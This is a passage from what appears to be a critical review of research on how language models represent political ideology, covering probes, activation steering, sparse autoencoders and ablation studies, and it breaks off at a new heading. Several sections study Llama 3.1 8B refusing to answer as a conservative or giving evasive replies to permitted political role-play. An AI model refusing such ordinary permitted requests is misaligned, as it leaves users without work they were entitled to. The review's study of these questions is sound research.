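where y is a politician's real score and the sum runs over the politicians in the training set. The second term penalises large weights, because 128 weights can fit a few hundred politicians partly by luck. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

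The ranking of the unseen politicians from the best single head in Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.85 with their real order, and averaging the best 32 heads raised it to 0.87. Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B gave similar results. Many of the most predictive heads were in the middle layers. Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15, so the probes weren't just finding patterns in noise. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones.

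Much of the 0.87 correlation probably comes from party. If two parties were equally large, a probe that placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.75. A correlation of 0.87 requires the order within each party to correlate with the real one at about 0.5. The heads therefore seem to carry some information about how conservative a Republican is, but they mainly distinguish Republicans from Democrats.

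Kim and colleagues also asked the models for statements in the voices of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. The predictions correlated at between 0.72 and 0.80 with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had learned more than a list of congressional scores. For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation was only 0.53. It was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries, which suggests that the probes capture a left-right scale specific to American politics and similar systems.

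In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on what politicians wrote instead of their names, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each layer, Tam trained a probe to predict the author's party from all 4,096 numbers the layer outputs at the tweet's last token. Tam measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random Republican tweet a more Republican score than a random Democratic one, so guessing would score 0.5. AUC rose from 0.53 at the first layer to above 0.92 at layer 14, and stayed between 0.92 and 0.945 in the remaining layers.

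When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time, while the probe scored 0.945. Tam infers that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. But the two figures measure different things, as Tam notes. The probe had also learned from a large set of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. The paper doesn't report keeping each politician's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data. If any politician's tweets were in both, the probe could have learned to recognise individual politicians' habits. Training a simple classifier on word counts would help to show how much of the probe's score depends on the network.

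### Telling views apart without favouring one

A probe that separates liberal from conservative text shows that the model represents the difference, not that it favours either side. For example, Kim and colleagues applied a probe at every token of an essay by Mistral 7B that gave arguments for and against immigration. The scores followed the view the text was presenting at each point. They were liberal where the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems.

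A probe can score well at identifying political leaning by picking up the model's judgement of someone else's opinion, and the setup of the experiment can make this more likely. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on left-wing and right-wing statements written by GPT-4o. Each statement was followed by the words "The leaning is", which prompt the model to classify what it has just read. The probes identified the leaning of new statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96% in eight small models.

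Averaging the probe's scores over text that a model writes without a persona may not reveal the model's default position. Kim and colleagues did this with 90 essays per model, and the averages were slightly to the right of zero in all three models (0.05 to 0.14). But when the same models completed statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o rated the results as liberal on average. The two sets of prompts differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they show that zero on the probe's scale can't be assumed to mean political neutrality. An essay could also move the average to the right merely by spending more words on conservative arguments.

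### Steering with a direction

Activation steering tests whether a pattern affects what the model writes. The researcher first needs a direction in the activations that runs from liberal to conservative. Kim and colleagues used the probe's weights. A simpler method is to record activations for many conservative and many liberal texts, average each set, and take the difference:

v = (μ_conservative - μ_liberal) / ‖μ_conservative - μ_liberal‖.

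Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. While the model writes, software then replaces the activation x at each new token with

x + ασv,

where σ is how much activations normally vary along v, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the model in the liberal direction.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and averages (4, 1) for conservative texts and (1, 5) for liberal ones. The difference is (3, -4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, -0.8). Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives its position on the scale, which is 1.6 for the conservative average and -3.4 for the liberal average. A text with an activation of (2, 2) lies between them at -0.4. Adding 3v moves it to (3.8, -0.4), which is 2.6 on the scale and beyond the conservative average. Strong steering can therefore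 produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and the text it generates often becomes incoherent. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than 40% of replies were coherent once α went beyond 30 in either direction.

Within that range, steering worked. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 short statements on nine issues and used GPT-4o to rate the politics of each one. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and rated conservatism was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. Some of the steered text was muddled, though. One statement said that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

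The best evidence that steering changes more than a few stock phrases comes from a test using a law to promote nuclear energy that Llama 2 couldn't have known about. Given a factual summary of the law, the model supported it whichever way it was steered, but for different reasons. It wrote about communities harmed by pollution when steered left and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Steering strength and rating correlated at 0.48 across 21 texts, though with so few texts the true figure could be far lower or higher.

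The same study shows why a probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. In Llama 2, probes could predict politicians' scores from heads in both the early-to-middle and later layers. Steering heads in the first 21 layers changed the politics of the text (a correlation of 0.54), but steering heads in the last 11 had no detectable effect (-0.02). The late heads carried political information that the model apparently did not use, at least not in a way that steering could change.

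### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions built from its average activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They applied the directions to the 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, where probes best separated the two sets, and gave the model the Political Compass Test. In English, the model's coordinates moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. The researchers report that the English directions also moved its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

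If so, the model represents some political differences in a similar way across languages. But in three of the four languages, steering also left many propositions without a usable answer. The table shows the average number of these propositions, out of 62, at the middle of the three steering strengths tested.

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
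| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

More than half of the answers are missing for liberal steering in Turkish, so its coordinates are hardly comparable with the unsteered ones. The Slovenian results are much better evidence that the directions carry over.

Movement on the PCT's economic axis is also more informative than movement on its social axis, because a direction that only made the model agree more often could shift the social score.

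### When steering goes the wrong way

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 18, where the partisan signal is already stable but later layers can still act on the change. The prompts were 150 sentence openings on contested issues, and each intervention changed the activation by 15% to 30% of its length. Some results were as expected. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a passage about a fairer and more effective system, and when steered right, it continued with "a nightmare for taxpayers".

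For two of the five political prompts that Tam displays, steering produced at least one argument for the wrong side. When steered right, the model continued "Repealing Obamacare would" with higher costs for patients and a list of medical charities that oppose repeal. It continued "Packing the Supreme Court would be" with the wrong side's argument in both directions. When steered left, it called court-packing a "grave threat" to democracy, in words it attributed to Barack Obama, and when steered right, it argued that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional.

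Tam nevertheless describes the effects as systematic and predictable, and treats the Obamacare example as a change in style. The paper gives no ratings or success rate for the 150 prompts, so we can't tell how common such failures were.

The steered model often attributed made-up quotations to real politicians, commentators and organisations, and Tam found that these sources usually belonged to the intended camp. The steering direction came from tweets labelled by party, so it may represent how partisans talk and whom they quote more than which policies they support. If so, adding it would make the text sound like one party's media without reliably changing its conclusion.

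A direction can also be confounded with agreement. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about inheritance as "a legitimate form of wealth" and steered it towards pro-market views. At a moderate strength it replied "That's absolutely right!" and praised inheritance, and at a higher strength it produced a string of words such as "believe", "support" and "agree". Agreeing is also the right-wing answer to this question. If the vector represents pro-market views rather than agreement, it should make the model *disagree* with a question that calls inheritance illegitimate, but the paper reports no such test.

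### One political direction or several?

A single left-right direction may mix several political views that usually go together in American politics. Hu and colleagues therefore built separate directions for economics (equality versus markets), foreign affairs (global versus national), civil questions (liberty versus authority) and society (progress versus tradition). They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite.

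In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and for state authority had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 but -0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model separates left-wing economics from authority only in later layers. Their method defines each direction as whatever varies most between paired left-wing and right-wing statements. In an early layer, that could be length or style, in which case the 0.85 would have little to do with politics.

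They also tested whether separate directions help on new material. A single left-right probe did well on statements like those in its training data but lost accuracy on statements from the 8 Values quiz and a media-bias website, while the specialised probes remained accurate. This supports using several dimensions. But the test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had also used 8 Values to define the concepts in their training data.

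Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to break activations into parts without choosing the political dimensions in advance. In the version that Tam used, the network computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x - b)),
x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The first line turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 32,768 candidate features and sets all but the 64 largest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of those 64 features, each multiplied by the feature's value in z. Training adjusts the two matrices, W_enc and W_dec, and the offset b until the rebuilt activation x̂ is close to x. Because so few features are active at once, each often corresponds to something a person can name, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate the feature most.

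At layer 18, a probe that used only these features separated the parties almost as well as one that used the raw activations (an AUC of 0.911 against 0.935). Tam inspected the ten features with the most weight and found that five had recognisable political content. One responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy, and another to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy. For each of these two features, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party. A third feature responded to angry tweets from both parties, and its top 30 were split 16 to 14.

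These features look more like talking points than general principles. Parties in opposition attack the administration, so the Republican feature may be partly tied to a period when Republicans were out of power. Tam steered only with the overall partisan direction, so we don't know whether changing one of these features would change the model's answers. This matters for attempts to measure ideological depth by counting political features, because a feature can respond to political text without affecting any political answer.

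### Does one direction work across tasks?

If a direction represents a general political outlook, it should affect different tasks consistently. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, using directions built with Kim and colleagues' method. In the first task, three models labelled 240 political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label for each number of heads Zhang steered.

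| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | -0.98 | -0.99 | -0.97 | -0.72 | -0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | -0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | -0.67 | 0.35 | -0.99 | -0.91 | -0.81 |

Zhang takes a negative correlation to mean that a model steered left labels more statements as conservative, as if it judged them from its new position. The thesis's scoring rule would imply the opposite, so the meaning of the signs is uncertain. Under either reading, steering had mostly opposite effects in the two Llama models, and in Llama 3.1 and Qwen the effect changed direction with the number of heads. The correlations use averages at a handful of steering strengths, so a correlation near 1 shows a regular effect, not necessarily a large one.

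In the second task, the models answered "as a liberal" or "as a conservative" when asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. As a liberal, every model chose Biden at every steering strength. As a conservative, Llama 3.1 and Qwen moved slightly towards Trump when steered right, but Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that votes may depend on other representations, such as views of the candidates, or that the persona in the prompt overrode the steering. Repeating the question without a persona would help to distinguish these explanations.

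The third task was to rewrite statements in neutral language. A strong push to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression" despite the instruction, and a strong push to the right soon made the text incoherent.

Zhang also applied text-based probes to images in a model that handles both. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average score correlated with the politicians' voting records at 0.54. Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognised some of the faces. Overall, the direction clearly carries over to new material when the task is to detect politics, but its effects on a model's decisions are much less consistent.

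### Which controls did the studies run?

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so steering experiments need controls. One control is to add random vectors of the same length and measure how far they move the political score. Another is to ask non-political questions while steering, to check that the steering vector doesn't change answers in general.

| Study | Random directions | Non-political prompts | New material or tasks |
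|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Recent events |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Four other languages |
| Tam | None reported | Five | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported for steering |
| Zhang | None reported | None reported for text | Labelling, voting, rewriting, images |

The lack of a comparison with random directions is a smaller problem when positive and negative values of α move the text in opposite political directions, as in Kim and colleagues' study. If steering only disrupted the model, both signs should have had similar effects. But a random direction might also make a model more agreeable with one sign and less agreeable with the other, which would look like a political shift if the questions were poorly balanced. Testing many random directions would show how often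 this happens.

Tam's five prompts gave mixed results. When asked where to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other cheaper cities if steered right. The direction therefore seems to include cultural associations as well as policy. Tam reports no effect on questions about cars and home energy. The answers about cars that Tam shows do differ, but not in a predictable political way, since the model recommended electric and hybrid cars when steered right.

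### Does the direction produce the default lean?

Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's political answers, which a probe alone cannot show. But the same direction may not produce the answers the model gives without steering. A model with no political lean could still have a direction that runs from liberal to conservative, because such a direction is useful for imitating either side.

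A more direct test is to remove the direction, which researchers call ablation:

x - (x · v)v.

This sets the activation's position along v to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. If the direction caused a model's default lean, removing it should make the lean disappear.

After Tam removed a direction associated with partisanship, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biography. However, it gave a conservative completion to "Medicare for All would" ("a step back for patient care") and a liberal one to "Repealing Obamacare would" (a public health crisis). Tam suggests that a left lean may be spread throughout the network, that partisanship may need more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what was removed. The first explanation can't account for the conservative completion. The other two could, but it's also possible that the completions follow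 the kind of article in which such sentences usually appear.

It is also unclear whose politics the direction represents. Tam presents it as the model's picture of the user, but the tweets came from politicians, and the steering experiments never varied who was asking. A researcher could test this by giving a model a balanced questionnaire from askers with different politics, recording its position along the direction for each asker, and repeating the test with the direction removed. If the position changed with the asker, and removing the direction eliminated the differences in the model's answers to different askers but left its default lean in place, the direction would represent the user's politics. If the position stayed the same for every asker, and removing the direction eliminated the lean while removing random directions did not, that would be good evidence that the lean depends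 on a structure that belongs to the model.

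## What is ideological depth, and how well has it been measured?

Tam found a few internal features in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to one party's talking points. If a model's political knowledge consists of such features, a model with more of them might answer more easily from different points of view. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) builds a measure called ideological depth on this idea. The paper compares two small instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and concludes that Gemma is much deeper.

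Kabir and colleagues define ideological depth by two properties, steerability and feature richness. Steerability here means only how reliably a model follows political instructions without refusing. Feature richness is the breadth and coherence of the political features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in the model's activations. Kabir and colleagues expect the two to go together but give no formula for combining them, so we can't say how deep a model is if it has many political features but refuses political instructions.

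### A conclusion that changed direction

Kabir and colleagues posted their paper in August 2025 and revised it in November. The first version's abstract associated low steerability with richer political features, which would make the model that resists instructions the deeper one. But its main text reported that Gemma was easier to steer and had more political features than Llama, which often refused. The revised paper agrees with the original main text and now includes high steerability in the definition of depth.

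The two readings correspond to commitment and competence. Kabir and colleagues now equate depth with competence and attribute Llama's refusals to a lack of capability. Even a perfect measure of competence wouldn't show whether a model has a political position of its own.

The current definition also settles half of the comparison in advance. Gemma follows political instructions more readily than Llama, so it counts as deeper on the first part of the definition whatever its activations contain. Whether Gemma really has more political features, and whether they explain its behaviour, are still empirical questions.

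### Personas, arguments and refusals

The questions came from a set of 1,000 two-option questions, published in 2023 and designed to detect liberal views in language models. Kabir and colleagues kept 126 for testing and used the other 874 to build steering directions. They asked the test questions under nine conditions, combining three personas (none, liberal or conservative) with three kinds of argument (none, liberal or conservative). Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the arguments. The researchers scored a liberal answer 1 and a conservative one 0, and recorded refusals and unusable answers separately.

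Telling a model to answer as a conservative shifted its answers more than giving it conservative arguments. Gemma took on both personas readily, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on social issues. Across conditions, Llama gave no usable answer to about 22% of questions on LGBTQ+ rights and 16% on traditional values. These rates rest on few questions. Only 4.4% of the original set concerned LGBTQ+ rights, so the test probably included five or six statements on the topic.

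Both models were less consistent as conservatives than as liberals, which Kabir and colleagues take as a sign that the models' representations of conservative views are unstable. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated, because the variance of two-option answers depends only on how evenly they are split. Both models initially gave liberal answers to nearly every question, so almost anything that moved them towards conservative answers would have made them look less stable.

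The researchers also estimated ideal points in two dimensions, treating each condition as a separate voter. They had checked the method on real legislative votes, where both dimensions were stable only after they fixed the positions of three politicians in advance. This check is good evidence that the software works on a legislature, but much weaker evidence that nine sets of answers from one model contain two political dimensions.

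A similar problem affects their factor analysis. They report that the first factor explains about 40% of the variance in the answers, and conclude that the questions mostly measure one thing. According to the appendix, eight factors explain all of the variance. But the analysis used only nine sets of answers, one per condition. Nine points can differ from their average in at most eight independent directions, so eight factors would explain all of the variance even if the answers were random.

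If the answers were coin tosses, the first factor would explain only about 18% of the variation, so the 40% reflects a real pattern. But the researchers created much of that pattern by telling the model to be liberal in three conditions and conservative in three others. To learn whether the questions measure one underlying trait, they would need answers from many models or people whose politics they had not assigned.

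### Steering towards conservative answers

Kabir and colleagues next steered the models' activations with two methods. One adds the difference between the average activations for opposing answers. The other, called Steering Target Atoms, builds its direction from SAE features that respond differently to the two kinds of answer. After trying different layers, they applied both methods at layer 14 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma.

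Steering towards conservative answers lowered the share of liberal answers from nearly 100% to 45% in Gemma, but only from 96% to 80% in Llama. Gemma never refused, while Llama's average refusal rate ranged from 5.5% to 10.5%, depending on the method and on whether the prompt included an argument. The researchers conclude that Llama lacks the features needed to give conservative answers on many topics.

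However, Gemma's 45% is close to what guessing would produce. Each question has two options, so a model that steering had confused into answering A or B at random would give the liberal answer about half the time. Some of the movement is probably political, given Gemma's results under the conservative persona. To show that steering itself made Gemma conservative, the researchers would have to push the liberal share well below half, or show that the steered model picks the same conservative answers after the options are swapped.

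The comparison between the models also assumes that a given multiplier steers both equally strongly. Kabir and colleagues used the same range of multipliers, from 0 to -5, for each, but activations can differ greatly in scale between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average activation length of 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered, and chose a separate range of strengths for each model. Building a direction from a model's own activations partly corrects for this difference, but a multiplier of -5 could still steer one model more strongly than the other.

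### What the 7.3-fold figure counts

The paper's best-known result is that Gemma has about 7.3 times as many political features as Llama. Kabir and colleagues ran the 126 test statements through each model and counted every feature that became active on any token except the one that marks the start of the text. They counted features without checking that they were political, so the total includes any that the statements activated for punctuation, numbers or the layout of a multiple-choice question.

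The totals make it clear that most of these features can't be specifically political. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of about 131,000 features, meant to describe text of every kind. The 126 statements activated 14% of Gemma's dictionary and 3% of Llama's. Other counts in the same paper give smaller gaps:

| What the researchers counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on an average statement | not given | not given | 7.3 |
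| Different features active on at least one of the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features selected for further tests | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Features active more often on positive than negative examples | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Features active more strongly on positive than negative examples | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |

The last two rows come from the 874 training questions, where the positive examples appear to be the liberal answers and the negative examples the conservative ones. These rows come closest to counting political features, because a feature for something like punctuation should respond about equally to both sides. By these counts, Gemma has a little over twice as many political features as Llama. Even these counts may be too high, since they include features with any difference above zero, and small differences can arise by chance.

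The first two rows also show that Gemma's features were less specific to individual statements. Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features per statement but only 4.2 times as many distinct features overall, so its average feature was active on about 1.7 times as many statements. A feature that is active on many statements is more likely to represent something they all share, such as their format or the fact that they concern opinions, than a view on abortion or taxes.

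It's unclear how the researchers arrived at 71 and 16 features. They describe selecting features that responded more often *or* more strongly to the positive examples, but 368 Gemma features already meet the first condition. Requiring both conditions could give a number as low as 71.

They then tested how strongly features affect what the model writes. They intervened on each feature while the model processed the words "In my opinion," and measured the change in

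P = (1 - r/|V|) × p,

where p is the probability of the top-ranked token, r is its rank and |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A feature with a high score can greatly change the probability of a particular next token. The score has nothing to do with whether that token is political, so a feature that makes the model write "however" could do as well as one that makes it write "immigrants".

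Gemma's highest feature score was 0.88 and Llama's was 0.25, and Kabir and colleagues infer that Gemma contains a few features of extremely high quality. But Llama's average score was higher, at 0.018 against Gemma's 0.0024. Gemma's average can't cover only the 71 selected features. No score is negative, so one score of 0.88 would give 71 features an average of at least 0.012, and an average of 0.0024 requires at least 367 features. The two averages therefore seem to cover different kinds of sets, and neither supports a conclusion about which model has better political features.

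### Could the autoencoders produce the gap?

Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE's features depend heavily on the text used to train it, but they say their comparison is largely controlled because both dictionaries are the same size and come from comparable text. However, the makers of an SAE also choose a separate sparsity setting, and the number of features active at once depends on that setting, not on dictionary size.

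For Llama, Kabir and colleagues used an SAE from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Its makers set a threshold so that about 50 features are active on an average token. This number was the same for their small and large dictionaries, and it did not rise significantly when they applied the SAEs to the instruction-tuned model. The Gemma SAE came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection with several SAEs for each layer and dictionary size, each with a different level of sparsity. Kabir and colleagues don't specify which one they used.

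Suppose Gemma's SAE had 100 active features per token and Llama's had 50. If features repeated from one token to the next at the same rate in both models, Gemma would show twice as many features per statement even if it encoded no more political information. With the same rate of repetition, Gemma's SAE would need about 365 active features per token, against Llama's 50, to account for the whole 7.3-fold gap. The sparsity setting could therefore have produced a large part of the gap, but we can't calculate how much without knowing which SAE the researchers used.

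Even without that information, the researchers could run a simple control by counting the active features on 126 statements about cooking or car repair. If Gemma again had seven times as many as Llama, the gap would reflect the SAEs or some general difference between the models. If the gap were much smaller on these statements than on political ones, there would be better reason to think that Gemma has richer political representations.

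The SAEs' training data also differed more than Kabir and colleagues indicate. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma's SAE on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's training data. Kabir and colleagues name a version of the Pile, a public collection of text, as the source, but Lieberum and colleagues describe the Pile as a different dataset on which they tested the SAEs. Llama's SAE was trained on SlimPajama, another public collection. We don't know which of these sources contained more politics, but an SAE trained on more political text would probably have a larger share of features about politics.

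Another mismatch, probably less serious, is that Llama's SAE was trained on the base model, whereas Gemma's was apparently trained on the instruction-tuned version. The researchers mention only Llama's SAE as an exception, and the Gemma collection includes an SAE for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model. The makers of both collections found that SAEs trained on base models worked almost as well on instruction-tuned models.

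A model with few active features may still have plenty of political information. The probe that Tam trained on tweets already separated the parties well at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, the layer where Kabir and colleagues counted features. Tam also found that partisanship starts out spread across more directions than a sparse dictionary can capture, and becomes concentrated in fewer features only as the network processes the text. Kabir and colleagues propose checking their results with probes, and Tam's probe suggests that Llama doesn't lack political information, at least about party.

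### What do the feature labels add?

Kabir and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read short descriptions of the active features from the public website Neuronpedia. It rated how well each set of descriptions fitted together, from 1 to 5, and tried to identify the topic of the original statement from them. Llama's sets mostly scored about 2, while many of Gemma's scored between 3 and 5. In 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini reported with full confidence that no topic fitted the descriptions.

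The researchers see this as evidence that the difference between the models is real. But this evidence isn't independent of the feature counts, because it relies on the same SAEs. If Gemma's SAE activates more features per statement, its lists of descriptions will tend to be longer, and so more likely to include one that gives the topic away. A fairer test would give GPT-4o-mini the same number of descriptions for each model.

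The instructions also included the statement GPT-4o-mini was supposed to classify, but told it to rely only on the descriptions. It may not have been able to ignore the statement. This would have affected both models' results, so it doesn't explain Gemma's advantage, but it makes the classifications a poor measure of how much the descriptions convey.

When GPT-4o-mini chose a topic, it was about equally accurate for the two models. By our count from the paper's charts, it was right in 149 of 212 cases for Gemma (70%) and 13 of 20 for Llama (65%). The two models differ mainly in how often GPT-4o-mini chose a topic at all, as we would expect if Gemma's lists were longer.

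The charts should be read with some caution. The researchers list 34 statements about the military as correctly classified, but their chart shows that GPT-4o-mini assigned those 34 to social welfare and classified only 8 others correctly. Only 1% of the 1,000 questions are about military spending, so the chart must also count some statements several times.

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that it can't be trusted to describe what the feature causes. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled for disclaimers in which the model says it is only an AI. When they suppressed it, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would predict. The text remained fluent, but the model also referred to itself as "we" in every reply, up from 6%, which the label gave no reason to expect.

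Similarly, a feature labelled "political discourse" might help a model recognise political text, adopt a formal tone or decide when to refuse, so the label alone isn't enough reason to count the feature as political knowledge.

### Removing Gemma's political features

Kabir and colleagues ran one experiment to test what some of these features cause. They set the 71 selected features in Gemma to zero and repeated the questions with arguments attached. Before this ablation, Gemma refused or gave no usable answer at most 3% of the time on any topic. Afterwards, the rate was higher on most topics and ranged from 1% to 17%. The ablated model often gave generic, cautious replies like Llama's. The researchers call this strong causal evidence that refusals can result from missing capability.

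The rise in refusals is the most interesting result in the paper because it comes from changing one model rather than comparing two. But Gemma still gave a usable answer at least 83% of the time on every topic. Either the 71 features are only a small part of what Gemma needs to answer political questions, or other features can mostly replace them. If losing them has so little effect, a shortage of similar features may not be enough to explain why Llama refuses.

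The experiment also needs a control that removes 71 features unrelated to politics, but the researchers report none. They acknowledge that a general loss of capability may explain some of the unusable answers, though they say this was less common than refusal. An instruction-tuned model might also respond to general damage with a stock refusal, so a refusal doesn't prove that the missing features were political.

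Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show why the control matters. They suppressed three features in the small model Qwen3 1.7B, associated with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when any one feature was suppressed. When all three were suppressed together, some of the recipes and instructions kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Suppressing several features together can therefore damage output on tasks that seem unrelated to the features' labels, even if suppressing each one alone does not.

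They then compared this result with two controls. In the first, they added random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. This produced the meaningless codes in 6 of 2,400 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the three chosen features. In the second, they suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the disturbance. None of the 360 resulting texts contained the codes, but between 8% and 54% of them, depending on the set, were degenerate by a standard test, for example because they repeated one word over and over. With the original three features, 4% of texts were degenerate.

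The rate of degenerate text alone would have suggested that the unrelated features mattered more. The chosen features stood out only in the kind of damage they caused. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed activations far in a fixed direction, which may be more disruptive than setting features to zero, so their rates don't apply to Gemma. But their results suggest that removing 71 unrelated features could also have increased Gemma's unusable answers.

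An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so inserting one can damage a model even when no features are removed. When He, Shu and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Llama with rebuilt ones, the base model became measurably worse at predicting text. If Kabir and colleagues removed features by inserting rebuilt activations into Gemma, similar damage could have caused some of the extra refusals. They could check by running the activations through the SAE without removing any features.

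A good control would therefore remove several random sets of 71 non-political features that are active about as often and as strongly as the political ones. The researchers would then test all the altered models on political questions, non-political questions and non-political role-plays. If only removing the political features made Gemma refuse more, and only on political questions, the case for a political deficit would be much stronger.

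Even that would show only that a deficit *can* cause refusals, which is the claim in the abstract. In their discussion, Kabir and colleagues say that Llama's refusals do come from a deficit and not from its safety training. The ablation can't support this, because they altered Gemma and changed nothing in Llama that would test the explanation.

### One steerable model and one that refuses

Two models are too few to show that depth "predicts refusal behavior", as Kabir and colleagues say it does. With only two models, any two measures on which they differ will have a correlation of exactly +1 or -1. Even if steerability and the number of features were unrelated, the more steerable model would have more features half the time. Llama and Gemma also have different developers, training data and safety training, any of which could explain why one refuses more. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that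 their results may not apply to larger models or to models trained in other ways, and that their topics are specific to American politics.

They could use data they already have to better test whether missing political features cause refusals. If so, Llama should refuse most often on the statements that activate the fewest political features. Llama's SAE is the same for every statement, so its settings can't explain why the model answers some and refuses others. Comparing 126 statements would also be far more informative than comparing two models, though the researchers would have to account for some topics being more sensitive than others.

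In *SAE-SSV*, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to steer the base versions of the same two models from left-wing to right-wing text, and found no such advantage for Gemma. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. Their own method, which uses SAE features, succeeded 60.5% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 55.0% in Gemma 2 9B. Steering also succeeded more often in Llama with three of the four other methods they tested. Some of the Llama features they used had explicitly political labels.

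This doesn't directly contradict the results of Kabir and colleagues, who tested instruction-tuned models on two-option questions. But it suggests that Llama could produce conservative text before instruction tuning. It may have learned to refuse during that training without losing the underlying knowledge, which is closer to the account of Llama in *The Neutral Mask*.

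## Do refusals and neutral answers show missing knowledge or training?

The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B often avoids taking a political side, and two papers explain this differently. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, the renamed current version of the paper on ideological depth, attributes the model's refusals to a shortage of political features. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam argues that the model has plenty of partisan structure, but that alignment training, which teaches a base model its developer's norms, keeps this structure out of the text. A refusal may therefore mean that there is little to measure if Kabir is right, but a neutral answer may conceal substantial partisan structure if Tam is right.

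Kabir told the model to answer as a conservative and counted how often it chose neither option. Tam gave it the beginnings of sentences, without a persona, and got balanced replies. These are different behaviours, so both sets of observations could be correct. Kabir and Tam disagree about what the network contains.

### The same prompts before and after training

Tam wrote 84 sentence openings on contested issues, historical events, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, and gave them to the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model. Tam recorded the activation at layer 18 for each prompt and scored it along the direction that had separated Republican from Democratic tweets in the earlier steering study. Higher scores are more Republican.

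| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | -0.500 | -0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different SAE features active across the prompts | 706 | 244 |

The scores spanned 1.753 points before training and about 0.4 after. The base model's text often favoured one side, though not always the same one. The model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The tuned model described Medicare for All as a proposed reform, gave arguments for and against abortion access, and introduced the Heritage Foundation as conservative before listing its positions.

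Tam judged the tuned model's replies to be balanced on all 84 prompts but reports no independent ratings. A reply can list both sides and still give one the better arguments, so blind ratings would be useful.

### A scale made for one model

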